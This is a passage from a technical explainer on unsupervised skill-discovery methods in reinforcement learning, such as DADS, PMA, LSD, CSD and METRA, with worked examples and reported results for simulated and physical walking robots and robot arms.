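The objective can be written as the average of ln p(s′ | s, z) − ln p(s′ | s). Neither probability is available to the agent, so DADS trains a network q(s′ | s, z), the *skill-dynamics model*, to estimate the first. As with DIAYN's discriminator, substituting this estimate can only understate the objective, and the gap shrinks as the model's predictions improve.

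The second probability is an average over all the skills that might be running. DADS estimates it by drawing L skills at random and averaging the model's predictions for them, which gives the reward

r = ln [q(s′ | s, z) / Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)] + ln L.

If L = 4, a transition might have a probability of 0.8 under the skill that produced it and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 under the four sampled skills. The sampled skills' probabilities sum to 0.8, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.8) + ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A transition with a probability of 0.2 under its own skill and under each of the four sampled skills earns ln(0.2/0.8) + ln 4 = 0.

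Sharma and colleagues show that errors in this second estimate, of p(s′ | s), instead make the objective look larger than it is, so the DADS reward is not a true lower bound. The estimate also assumes that every skill is equally likely to be running in every state, which they consider reasonable for walking, where a skill should work from any position.

For the Ant, training repeats four steps:

1. Run randomly drawn skills for 200 steps each, until there are 2,000 steps of experience.
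2. Train the skill-dynamics model to predict the changes of state in this experience.
3. Compute the rewards with the updated model, using L = 500.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that DIAYN also uses.

The skill codes can be continuous. When the code was two numbers between −1 and 1, the Ant's direction of travel changed smoothly with the code, and its paths were more diverse than those of 20 separate skills.

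### Planning with the learned model

When a task arrives, the agent searches for a good sequence of skills by simulating their effects:

1. Draw candidate sequences of codes at random around a current best guess.
2. Use the skill-dynamics model to predict the path for each candidate, and score the path with the task reward.
3. Move the best guess towards the candidates with higher scores, and repeat.
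4. Run the first skill for a while, then plan again from the state it has led to.

In tasks that gave a reward only at the goal, the planner looked 100 steps ahead, choosing four skills of 25 steps each. With two numbers per code, it had to choose eight numbers, compared with 800 if it had planned the torque on each of the Ant's eight joints at every step.

Klissarov and colleagues point out that planning with longer behaviours also lets a model cover the same period in fewer predictions and so accumulate less error. DADS doesn't gain this benefit, because its model still predicts one step at a time. A plan of 100 steps depends on 100 predictions in a row, so easily predictable skills help a great deal.

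### Results on the Ant

Sharma and colleagues measured how widely a single skill's paths spread relative to the distance travelled. DADS skills had much lower variance than DIAYN skills, even though both methods used the x-y prior. A DIAYN skill can produce varied paths within its own part of the floor and still be recognisable, but this variation makes it hard to build a route from several skills.

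In a second test, the researchers trained a controller to steer the Ant to a goal by choosing a skill every ten steps. The controller succeeded with DADS skills but failed with DIAYN skills. The DADS planner did about as well as the successful controller, which needed another 200,000 steps of experience for each goal.

Although DADS had practised without goals, its planner also stayed closer to the goal on average than three versions of an established method that learns to predict the effects of individual actions. One version learned from random actions, another from attempts to reach goals like those in the test, and the third from attempts to reach the test goal itself.

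Another experiment compared DADS with an agent trained with a reward to reach goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. DADS was competitive in that range. For goals farther away, the goal-trained agent suddenly got much worse, while DADS declined gradually. When the only reward came on arrival, the goal-trained agent could not navigate at all, but DADS still did well for goals up to about 20 metres away.

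All these tasks involve reaching a place on the floor, and the x-y prior had already encouraged the agent to vary its position there. The results are good evidence that DADS uses this hint better than DIAYN does, but we can't infer much from them about tasks that don't involve travelling. The paths of DADS skills also varied more without the prior.

### Flips, poses and small steps

DADS discourages the half-cheetah from flipping because the landing is hard to predict. The skills it learns for the Ant rarely turn the robot over, and even the unstable humanoid learned steady gaits. This stability is usually desirable, but one task in the *URLB* benchmark is to make a two-legged walker flip, and an agent that had avoided flips during practice would be poorly prepared for it.

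The exact objective doesn't rule out flips, however. The table compares four ways of using two equally likely skills from the same starting state.

| What the two skills do | H(s′ \| s) | H(s′ \| s, z) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One steps left, the other right | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both flip and land at random in the same four places | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Both flip, but each lands at random in two places of its own | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

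In the last row, the random landings add as much to the diversity term as they add to the unpredictability that DADS subtracts, so the flips earn the same reward as the steps. In practice, the steps earn more because the skill-dynamics model has limited accuracy. If it cannot learn which landings belong to which skill, and gives all four a probability of ¼ under both skills, the flips earn 0 and the steps still earn 0.69. A more accurate model could make the two rewards equal again.

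The approximation also means that DADS can reward frozen poses. If each skill holds its own pose, the current state identifies the skill, so the next state adds no information about it. The exact DADS objective is then 0, whereas DIAYN's would be 0.69. But the reward that DADS computes also depends on what the other skill would do in the same pose. Suppose that, in the first skill's pose, the model gives staying put a probability of 0.8 under the first skill and 0.2 under the second, which would move towards its own pose. The average is 0.5, so the first skill receives a reward of ln(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.47 for holding still.

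DADS doesn't favour large movements either. Before training the model, it divides the changes of state by their standard deviation. If half the skills move the Ant 1 centimetre to the left in a step and half move it 1 centimetre to the right, the standard deviation is 1 centimetre. If they move it 1 millimetre instead, the standard deviation is 1 millimetre. In both cases the divided changes are -1 and 1, so the two sets of skills earn the same reward.

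### Predictable MDP Abstraction

*Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL* (Park and Levine, 2023) applies the idea of predictability to single actions. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of an environment, including its states, actions and transition probabilities. In their method, PMA, the agent picks a code z at each step instead of choosing the robot's action directly, and a learned network translates the code into motor commands. Training favours codes whose effects are easy to predict, so the agent loses access to chaotic actions.

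The objective adds a third term to the two in DADS:

−H(s′ | s, z) + H(s′ | s) + information gained about the model.

PMA estimates the third term from the variance of five models' predictions, as the Disagreement method does, and multiplies it by a weight β. When β = 0 and the code stays fixed for a whole episode, PMA becomes DADS.

Drawing a new code at every step also makes every code equally likely in every state, which is an assumption behind the reward. Sharma and colleagues had tried this with DADS and found that the skills were no longer useful. It is less of a problem for PMA, which only needs a set of actions to plan with and doesn't need skills that last more than one step.

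Park and Levine tested PMA on 13 tasks with seven simulated robots. PMA with a planner similar to the one in DADS did best on most tasks and was the only method to succeed on the Ant. On the Ant, models of the original actions often made errors that led the robot to flip over. DADS predicted its own returns fairly accurately, but those returns were well below PMA's because the DADS skills covered less of what the robot could do.

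An ordinary model still made substantial errors when its hidden layers were enlarged from 256 to 2,048 units, even though the simulation contains no randomness. This suggests that flips would stay hard to predict even with a considerably better model than the one in DADS.

The paper derives a condition for when removing actions is worthwhile. With other things equal, the gain in the model's accuracy must exceed the loss from actions that the agent can no longer imitate. Suppose the model's error falls from 0.30 to 0.10. If the lost actions add an error of 0.15 on some task, the total is 0.25, so PMA has the better guarantee. If they add 0.25, the total is 0.35, so the original actions have the better guarantee.

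Park and Levine argue that most tasks don't require unpredictable behaviour. For example, a driver rarely needs to know all the ways a car can break. They accept that PMA may do badly on tasks that do require it. The weight β also needs tuning. They used 0.03 for most of the robots, but 5 for the walker and 50 for the hopper.

### Twenty hours on a physical robot

DADS needed about 16 million steps to learn its Ant skills with the x-y prior, far too many for a physical robot. Its successor, off-DADS, reuses old experience and learned up to four times faster in simulation. The reward changes as the model learns, so off-DADS recomputes it for the stored steps. The skills change too, so old experience can misrepresent what a skill does now. To correct for this when training the model, off-DADS weights each stored step by how likely the current policy is to choose the same action, relative to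 the policy that collected it. A step whose action is now three times as likely counts three times, and weights are kept between 0.1 and 10.

Sharma and colleagues trained the method on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, in a walled area that initially measured 4 by 4 metres. Cameras tracked the robot's position, and the skill-dynamics model used only the x and y coordinates. Training took 20 hours over three days, including maintenance, and used about 300,000 steps.

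The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but moved in fairly random directions. After about 16 hours it could reliably walk in different directions. In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, it travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once. With the planner, it could also walk to a marked goal without further training.

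People still helped a lot. They set the robot upright after falls, tightened its screws and sometimes replaced its motors. The rule for ending episodes also helped. An episode stopped when the robot tilted more than about 25 degrees, and Sharma and colleagues say it first learned to stand to prolong its episodes. The Gym hopper had the same incentive to stay upright.

### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

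In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) also trained directly on hardware. Their method, URSA, learned a range of gaits on the four-legged Unitree A1 from five hours of experience. It defines a skill by the average values of certain features, such as how often each foot touches the ground. For example, a gait in which the left feet touch the ground 80% of the time and the right feet 30% might be a limp. The policy is trained to maximise task reward while staying close to the chosen averages.

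Having many gaits helped when the researchers disabled some of the robot's joints. By trying different skills, the robot could find one that relied less on the damaged leg, in one case within eight attempts. URSA beat the alternatives in three of five damage tests on the real robot, though with only two runs of each. Unlike D'Kitty, the robot received a reward for moving forward. Grillotti and colleagues also specified which states were safe, and people carried the robot back whenever it left the training area.

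Other researchers train in simulation and transfer the result to a robot. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) use skill discovery to help a robot explore while it learns to cross obstacles, and their physical robot leapt over a gap. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that can follow new reward functions without further training. When the researchers combined a reward for walking backwards with one for raising its arms, the robot did both at once.

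In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) judge the off-DADS skills to be relatively simple, with undesirable artefacts in the motion. In their method, the user divides the state into parts, such as position and orientation, and chooses a skill objective for each. A separate reward encourages a stable posture, and penalties limit the forces on the joints. An operator could combine the skills on a real four-legged robot, for instance by making it walk while tilting its body. A planner that strings skills together needs the robot to respond when the skill code changes, but they found that robots trained with one skill per episode tended to ignore a later change. They therefore changed the skill several times within each training episode.

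The inputs to a skill objective can matter as much as the objective itself. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills for a simulated A1 with DIAYN's reward, varied the discriminator's inputs, and measured how much of the range of velocities and body tilts the skills covered.

| What the discriminator observes | Coverage |
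|---|---|
| Velocities of the body | 42.9% |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt, joint angles and joint speeds | 22.2% |
| The same inputs, divided among three discriminators | 58.7% |

When one discriminator received all the inputs, the reward rose fastest, but most of the skills were stationary poses. The coverage measure leaves out joint angles, which puts such skills at a disadvantage, but standing still is a poor result by any measure of locomotion. The experiment used DIAYN's reward, so it doesn't show whether DADS would also produce poses from these inputs.

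Three discriminators worked better because the reward is their average. If every skill holds a pose, the discriminator that receives only velocities can't distinguish the skills and adds nothing to the reward. With 100 skills, the reward for frozen poses is at most ⅔ × ln 100 ≈ 3.07 per step, compared with 4.61 for skills that also differ in velocity. Cui and colleagues transferred the resulting skills to a real A1 robot. They had divided the inputs into groups by hand, and they aim to reduce the need for such expert knowledge in later work.

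## Travelling far and moving objects (LSD and CSD)

DADS gives the same reward for steps of 1 centimetre and 1 millimetre, and DIAYN's reward doesn't depend on distance either. In 2022, Park and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), which keeps the idea that different codes should lead to different states but gives a larger reward when those states are further apart.

### From information to distance

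LSD starts from the objective of VIC, which compares the first and last states of an episode. Let φ be a learned representation, and let u = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) be the change in it from the first state to the last. With continuous codes, VIC's lower bound on the mutual information is, up to a constant, the average of

−½‖z − u‖² = u·z − ½‖u‖² − ½‖z‖².

The codes come from a fixed distribution, so the average of ½‖z‖² is constant. The alignment term, u·z, is large when u points in the same direction as the code. The regulariser, −½‖u‖², penalises the length of u.

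Suppose z is the single number 1. Without the constant, the score is u − ½u², which is highest at u = 1. As with DIAYN, bending a knee can score as high as crossing the room, and walking further adds nothing to the score.

LSD drops the regulariser and keeps u·z. On its own, this term has no maximum. If φ multiplies every joint angle by a million, a bend of 0.01 radians gives u = 10,000, and a larger multiplier gives more. LSD therefore adds a *Lipschitz constraint*:

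‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Now φ cannot stretch distances, so u is at most as long as the distance between the first and last states. Once φ has reached that limit, the agent can only get more reward by ending further from where it started.

The constraint makes the size of a movement matter, so it separates solutions that used to tie, as the preference for small numbers did in the earlier x + y = 1 example.

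Suppose two skills have the codes +1 and −1 and start from the same state. Their rewards add up to φ(s₊) − φ(s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are their final states. This total is at most 0.1 if the final states are 0.1 units apart, but it can reach 10 if they are 10 units apart. The mutual information is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats in both cases.

The agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode for its reward. At each step it receives

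r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

and the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up. If φ goes from 0 to 2 to 5 and z = 1, the rewards are 2 and 3, which sum to 5. To enforce the constraint, Park and colleagues use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer of the network so that it cannot stretch distances. When they added the same normalisation to DIAYN, the Ant still didn't travel far, because DIAYN's objective gives φ no reason to grow.

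### What LSD's robots learned

Without the x-y prior, LSD learned skills that took the Ant far from the start in almost every direction. The simulated humanoid learned to walk or run in various directions. To measure coverage, Park and colleagues ran 200 episodes with random codes and counted the 1 × 1 squares of floor the robot entered, averaging over eight training runs. LSD covered the most floor on both robots, even when the researchers gave the other methods the x-y prior or hid the coordinates from their policies. The humanoid also received a bonus of 0.03 for every step it stayed alive, though the researchers found that the size of the bonus made little difference.

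The representation suggests why the Ant walked. It tracked the robot's x and y position and had almost no correlation with the leg joints. A joint has a limited range and has to swing back and forth during a walk, so it contributes little to the distance between the first and last states, whereas the robot can keep moving farther from its starting point.

A user can also steer the robot to a goal without planning or further training, by choosing the code that points from φ(current state) to φ(goal). Park and colleagues tested this with a point that could move at most 10 units along each axis during a training episode. When they placed goals up to 80 units away along each axis and allowed 100 steps, LSD reached 92% of them. DIAYN, with the x-y prior, reached every goal within the training range but only 15% of the goals in the larger area.

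With a fixed set of codes, the skills were more varied. The 16 skills that the Ant learned included:

- five that moved across the floor
- six that rotated the body
- three that held a pose
- two that flipped the robot over.

This version needs codes that average to zero. With the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), an Ant that walked 10 units in the same direction under both could increase both entries of φ and earn about 7 for each code. With (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same walk would lose under one code whatever it gained under the other.

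LSD's fixed skills also did better than those of DIAYN and DADS at jumping hurdles, turning to a given angle and flipping to a given orientation. LSD's score on the hurdles rose with longer practice, unlike theirs. These results are better evidence of useful variety than floor coverage is, because LSD's objective encourages floor coverage almost directly.

### Scale, images and going far

Distance depends on how the designer measures the state. If the simulator reported positions in metres and joint angles in degrees, bending a knee by 29 degrees would count as a larger change than walking 10 metres. Park and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each variable by its standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random actions. This convention is reasonable, but it also determines which skills count as travelling far.

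When states are camera images, the distance between them may have little to do with what happened in the scene. A change in lighting alters every pixel, whereas moving a small object across a table may alter only a few. Park and colleagues suggest learning a suitable representation first, but they didn't test this.

With continuous codes, LSD mainly learns to go as far as possible. It uses the direction of the code but not its length, so a shorter code doesn't produce a shorter walk. With codes of three, four or five numbers, the Ant still mostly walked, and some codes sent it in the same direction.

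Without discounting, the sum of rewards also does not depend on what happens between the first and last states, so a robot that picks up a cup and puts it back exactly where it was earns zero total reward. LSD rewards large movements more than small ones, but its best solution is still useful only if later tasks call for large changes of state.

### Why a robot arm can ignore the object

The Fetch environments simulate a robot arm at a table with one object, which the arm can push, slide or pick up. If the gripper moves 0.5 metres and pushes the object 0.05 metres, the total change of state is √(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.5025 metres, half a percent more than if the object had stayed still. Carrying the object the full 0.5 metres raises the total to only about 0.71 metres. The arm can therefore get most of the reward by moving the gripper without touching the object, which is much easier to learn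 than grasping.

In the original LSD experiments, the arm did learn to move objects, and even to pick them up. But φ received only the object's position, so moving the gripper alone earned no reward. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) call this an "oracle" prior in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. It plays the same role as the x-y prior for the Ant. Without it, LSD moved the arm in many directions but rarely moved the object.

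### A constraint with any distance

The 2023 paper replaces the right-hand side of LSD's constraint with a general distance d. The agent maximises the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z subject to

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y).

LSD is the case where d(x, y) = ‖x − y‖. METRA uses the number of time steps between states instead.

Spectral normalisation only works for ordinary distance, so Park and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier λ. Training repeats three updates:

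1. Update the policy with the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.
2. Update φ to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ min(ε, d(s, s′) − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖).
3. Raise λ if the average of the min(…) term is negative, and lower it if the average is positive.

If d allows a change of 0.25 but φ changes by 0.40, the difference is −0.15, so λ rises and the violation is penalised more heavily. If φ instead changes by only 0.10, the difference is +0.15, but the formula caps it at ε (one millionth), so shrinking the change further would not increase the capped value. Unlike the fixed weight μ in the earlier example, λ adjusts automatically, starting from 3,000.

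The function d doesn't have to be a proper distance. Suppose d(x, y) = 25, but the agent can also go from x to y through a third state m, with d(x, m) = 2 and d(m, y) = 3. The constraint on these two steps limits the change in φ between x and y to at most 5. A transition therefore has a large effective distance only if the agent can't replace it with a series of easy ones.

### Counting rare changes as large

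Controllability-Aware Skill Discovery (CSD) uses a d that is large for changes the agent rarely makes with its current skills. A network learns to predict the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a separate standard deviation, or spread, for each variable. For a single variable,

d(s, s′) = ((s′ − μ(s)) / spread)²,

and for several variables CSD adds up these terms. Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next state.

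Take a gripper and an object that the model expects to stay where they are. The table compares their distances under LSD and CSD.

| Change | Spread | Distance in LSD | Distance in CSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Object moves by 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Object moves by 0.05, after much practice | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

At first, the small movement of the object counts a hundred times as much as the large movement of the gripper. As the agent practises moving the object, the spread grows and the advantage disappears, so the agent gains more by practising something else. The units also no longer matter, because measuring the object's position in centimetres multiplies both the movement and the spread by 100, which leaves d unchanged.

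Like curiosity, CSD rewards unusual changes, but the change in φ must also line up with the code. If an object jumps around at random regardless of the code, its movements line up with the code as often as they oppose it, so the average reward is zero. In practice, CSD's skills moved consistently in one direction, while the Disagreement method behaved chaotically and usually covered less ground.

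### Results with the arm and in a kitchen

Park and colleagues trained CSD, LSD, DIAYN and DADS on the Fetch tasks for 80,000 episodes, giving every method the full state. They counted the 0.1 × 0.1 squares that the object entered. Only CSD learned to move the object in all three environments. It also did best when a second controller had to combine each method's skills to move the object to a goal.

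The researchers then tried to get the same result from LSD by rescaling the state in two ways and by enforcing its constraint with a multiplier. None of these versions learned to manipulate the object, so a better choice of fixed units was not enough, at least among those they tried. When they gave the methods only the object's position, the older ones improved, but CSD was mostly comparable to the best of them even without this help.

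The researchers also ran a harder test in a simulated kitchen, with 13 tasks such as opening a microwave, turning on a light and moving a kettle. After training 16 skills with each method, they ran 50 episodes with random skill codes and counted a task as learned if at least one episode completed it. CSD learned about 10 of the 13 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. One success in 50 is a lenient criterion, but a controller that combined CSD's skills also performed specific tasks much better than controllers that used the other methods' skills.

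The distances changed during training much as the example suggests. After about 4,000 episodes, the distance for moving the sliding cabinet was large. It fell once the robot could open the cabinet, and the robot went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

### Is a rare change a useful one?

In these experiments, rare changes were often useful. An arm that moves at random seldom touches an object, and the later tasks all involved objects. An Ant that moves at random seldom gets far, and most of its later tasks involved reaching a place. The tests therefore provide good evidence that CSD finds changes that are hard to make, but they provide less evidence about changes that are both hard to make and unwanted.

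Dropping a cup from a shelf may be as rare as placing it there, and CSD's distance has no term that distinguishes the two. One of the 13 kitchen tasks is called KettleFall, so knocking the kettle over would presumably have counted as a success. Park and colleagues also warn that their distance may be unsuitable in environments where many changes are irreversible, because the constraint assigns the same distance to a change and its reversal. Like LSD, CSD favours large changes, so it may not find skills that involve slow movement.

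Rarity may not be enough to make the agent learn about each of several objects. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, tested CSD in a different simulated kitchen with butter, a meatball, a pot and a stove. They ran the learned skills for 10,000 steps, picking a new one at random every 50 steps, and gave one point for each step at which a task was complete. The table shows the average over eight runs.

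| Task | SUSD | DUSDi | LSD, CSD and METRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pot | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Meatball in the pot | 58.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot on the stove | 20.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Pot on the target | 13.8 | 0 | 0 |

SUSD gives each object its own part of the code, zᵢ, and its own representation, φᵢ. The reward is

r = Σ √dᵢ (φᵢ(sᵢ′) − φᵢ(sᵢ))·zᵢ,

where dᵢ is CSD's distance for object i alone. With the numbers from the first two rows of the earlier table, the weights are √0.25 = 0.5 for the gripper and √25 = 5 for the object. CSD has one code for the whole scene, so it can use that code up on whichever parts are easiest to control. DUSDi, a method from 2024, also divides the code among objects, but it rewards mutual information instead of distance.

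SUSD's best score was only 0.6% of the steps, and results varied widely between runs. Still, the other distance-based methods never completed any of the tasks by chance, so a controller combining their skills would have had little to learn from.

SUSD also needs someone to divide the state into objects. In a simple shooting game, it did worse when the researchers split the player's variables into two random groups, and worse again when they merged the player with the ammunition. In a game where each of ten agents could use only its own station, it did better when they grouped each agent with its station. That grouping reflects knowledge of the later tasks, much as the x-y prior does.

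### Rewarding influence on objects

Instead of rewarding distance and relying on it to bring the robot into contact with objects, some methods reward the contact itself. In MUSIC, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, reward the mutual information between the state of the robot and the state of its surroundings:

I(S_robot; S_surroundings).

Suppose the gripper is on the left of the table half the time and on the right the other half. If the object is always on the same side as the gripper, knowing where one is reveals where the other is, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If the object never moves, or moves independently of the gripper, the mutual information is 0. When each action leads to a single, distinct robot state, this mutual information equals the information that the action gives about the surroundings, so MUSIC is closely related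 to empowerment.

With MUSIC as its only reward, a Fetch arm learned to pick up the object. An arm trained with DIAYN alone mostly pushed or flicked it, but one trained with MUSIC first and DIAYN afterwards learned to pick it up and carry it to different places. MUSIC also helped with tasks that had a reward. For an agent that received both a task reward and an intrinsic reward for reaching goals, adding MUSIC raised the success rate from 21% to 95% for pushing and from 4% to 49% for picking and placing.

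Zhao and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to the object, but the gripper approached the object and barely touched it. MUSIC's reward was highest when the gripper quickly lifted the object, and close to zero when there was no contact or when the gripper held the object still. A robot that has to keep a cup steady would therefore get little reward. The exact objective is a form of mutual information, so it doesn't depend on how far the object moves. The designer also has to specify which variables belong to the robot.

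Many household tasks require one object to act on another, as when a knife cuts a peach. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SkiLD*, reward the agent for bringing about particular interactions. Each code has two parts: a graph g, which lists what should influence what during a step, and a number b, which asks for different ways of doing it. The reward is

r = 1 + λ ln q(b | s, g) if the step produces exactly the graph g, and 0 otherwise.

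Here λ is a fixed weight and q is a discriminator like DIAYN's. To detect whether one object influences another, SkiLD predicts the second object's next state with and without information about the first. Suppose a model gives a nail's movement a probability of 0.9 when its input includes the hammer's position and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the ratio of these, 9, exceeds a chosen threshold, SkiLD adds an arrow from the hammer to the nail in the graph.

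A scene with six objects, counting the robot, has 42 possible arrows, because each object may depend on all six objects and on the robot's action. That allows about 4.4 trillion graphs, most of them physically impossible. SkiLD therefore chooses only from graphs that have already occurred. A second policy chooses the graph and receives a reward of 1/√n if that graph has occurred n times, so the reward falls from 1 at the first occurrence to 0.1 at the hundredth. This novelty reward counts kinds of interaction, so a new knee angle alone doesn't increase it.

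In a simulated car-cleaning task, DIAYN and CSD learned to handle one object at a time, for example by picking up a rag or a bar of soap. SkiLD also learned to soak the rag in a sink and wipe the car with it. SkiLD did best on nine of ten household tasks. It was the only method with any success at cleaning the dirty rag and cutting the peach, though it was far from mastering either. It failed completely without the graphs.

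Wang and colleagues point out that SkiLD needs a state already divided into objects and accurate detection of influences. Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah say they could not include SkiLD in their comparison because it only works with small state spaces and few actions. A robot that interacts with many objects may also disturb things the task description doesn't cover. *Focused Skill Discovery* trains skills to control particular variables while limiting their side effects on the rest. This tripled the range of states the agents covered, and they avoided harmful side effects in later tasks with under-specified goals.

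## Distance measured in time steps (METRA), and the dispute over why it works

LSD and CSD measure distance using the numbers that describe a state, which works for positions and joint angles but not for camera images. Metric-Aware Abstraction (METRA), which Park and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead measures distance as the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Agents trained with METRA learned to walk from camera images, which no earlier method of this kind had achieved, but researchers disagree about whether this distance measure is the reason.

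### From mutual information to a Wasserstein distance

Mutual information compares two distributions. One is p(s, z), which gives the probability that each state and code occur together. The other is p(s)p(z), which is what we would see if states had nothing to do with codes. The comparison uses the divergence D from the section on empowerment, which ignores how far apart the states are. METRA uses the *Wasserstein distance* W instead. This is the least work that would turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels:

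I_W(S; Z) = W(p(s, z), p(s)p(z)).

Suppose two equally likely skills end 5 metres to the left and 5 metres to the right of the start. Making the final state independent of the skill by moving only the states requires moving half of the probability 10 metres, so the work is ½ × 10 = 5. If the skills end only 5 millimetres to either side, half of the probability moves 0.01 metres and the work is 0.005. The mutual information is 0.69 nats in both cases, as before.

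An agent cannot compute this quantity directly, so Park and colleagues simplify it in four steps:

1. A known theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, replaces the least work with a search for a score f(s, z). The score should be high for states and codes that occur together and low for random pairs, and it may not change faster than the distance does.
2. They write the score as φ(s)·ψ(z) and put a separate Lipschitz constraint on each part. With enough dimensions such a product can approximate any continuous score, but the two separate constraints are not quite equivalent to the original one.
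3. They consider only the last state of an episode, as VIC does, and write φ(s_T) as a sum of changes from step to step.
4. They set ψ(z) = z and use codes that average to zero, so the term for random pairs disappears.

This leaves the average of Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z, the same objective as in LSD and CSD. Those methods therefore also maximise a Wasserstein measure, but with different distances from METRA's.

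### At most one unit per step

METRA uses the general constraint from the previous section, with the fewest steps from x to y as d(x, y):

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y) for all states x and y.

Checking this directly would require the shortest path between every pair of states. Park and colleagues prove that a much simpler rule is equivalent:

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 whenever the agent can go from s to s′ in one step.

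If y is k steps from x, each step on the shortest path changes φ by at most 1, so the total change is at most k. Conversely, neighbouring states are one step apart, so the general constraint already limits the change in φ between them to 1.

Suppose two points are 1 metre apart with a wall between them, and the shortest way round takes 40 steps. If LSD measures positions in metres, φ can differ by at most 1 between the two points, so an agent that walks round the wall earns at most 1. Under METRA it can earn up to 40. Without the wall, if the direct walk takes 4 steps, METRA's limit drops to 4, while LSD's is still 1.

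The walk takes 40 steps however the agent observes the world. Doubling the brightness of the camera images doubles the distance between any two of them, but it doesn't change the number of steps. But the images do have to show where the agent is. In the experiments with walking robots, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the agent could infer its location. The coloured floor gives the agent less help than the x-y prior, because it doesn't specify that location matters.

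### The algorithm

METRA starts with a random policy and representation, an empty memory and a multiplier of λ = 30. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a code z at random, run the policy with that code for a whole episode, and store the experience. Do this for eight episodes.
2. Draw a batch of stored steps, and update φ to increase the average of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z + λ min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²), with ε = 0.001.
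3. Adjust λ as in CSD, raising it if the average of the min(…) term is negative.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, using the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

Suppose a step changes φ by 1.2 in the direction of a code of length 1. The first term is 1.2, but the squared change is 1.44, so the penalty is 30 × 0.44 = 13.2. Shortening the change to 1 removes the penalty and lowers the first term by only 0.2.

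The agent can also head for a goal without further training, in the same way as with LSD.

### What the representation keeps

A representation with two numbers cannot record everything about a robot, so METRA must select what to keep. Park and colleagues compare this selection to *principal component analysis*, a standard technique that summarises data by the directions in which they vary most. They prove that a simplified version of METRA is equivalent to this technique if ordinary distance can reproduce all the travel times and the states fill an ellipsoid. For example, if the states extend over 200 steps in one direction, 160 in a second and 10 in a third, a two-number representation keeps the first two directions.

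For a walking robot, the longest distances in time steps are across the floor. METRA's learned representation tracked x and y position for both the Ant and a humanoid that observed only images. Small, precise movements rank low. If bending a knee takes three steps, a skill that bends it and then holds the pose earns a total reward of at most 3, while a skill that walks for 200 steps can earn up to 200.

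Measuring distance in time steps does not always produce coordinated movement, though. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports that when METRA controlled a humanoid with a 69-dimensional action space, the humanoid's arms, legs, torso and head moved randomly and independently. A body with that many joints may have many ways to get far from its starting state, as measured in time steps, without walking.

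### Results in five environments

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, without the x-y prior or any rule that ended episodes early.

| Environment | Observations | Skill codes | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | 2 continuous numbers | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 18 numbers | 16 fixed codes | 200 |
| Quadruped | 64 × 64 colour images | 4 continuous numbers | 400 |
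| Humanoid | 64 × 64 colour images | 2 continuous numbers | 400 |
| Kitchen | 64 × 64 colour images | 24 fixed codes | 50 |

The METRA paper measured coverage by running 48 random skills and counting the 1 × 1 squares of floor that the robot entered, the unit intervals that the half-cheetah entered, or how many of the six kitchen tasks were completed. Over eight training runs, METRA had the best coverage in most environments. It was the only method that learned to move around with the image-based quadruped and humanoid. LSD learned to walk when it observed the state directly but failed with images.

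In a second test, a controller chose among the frozen skills every 25 or 50 steps. The half-cheetah had to reach goals up to 100 units away or jump hurdles, the Ant had to visit four goals in turn, and the other two robots had to reach a single goal. METRA's skills were best or nearly best on all five tasks. METRA also came first on five sets of goals that it had to reach without further training, ahead of LEXA, which trains one policy to explore and another to reach goals.

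Most of these tasks involve reaching a place, which METRA's objective favours. The hurdle and kitchen tasks are better evidence of general usefulness. With fixed codes, METRA also learned a backflip and a static posture.

### One-way changes and straight lines

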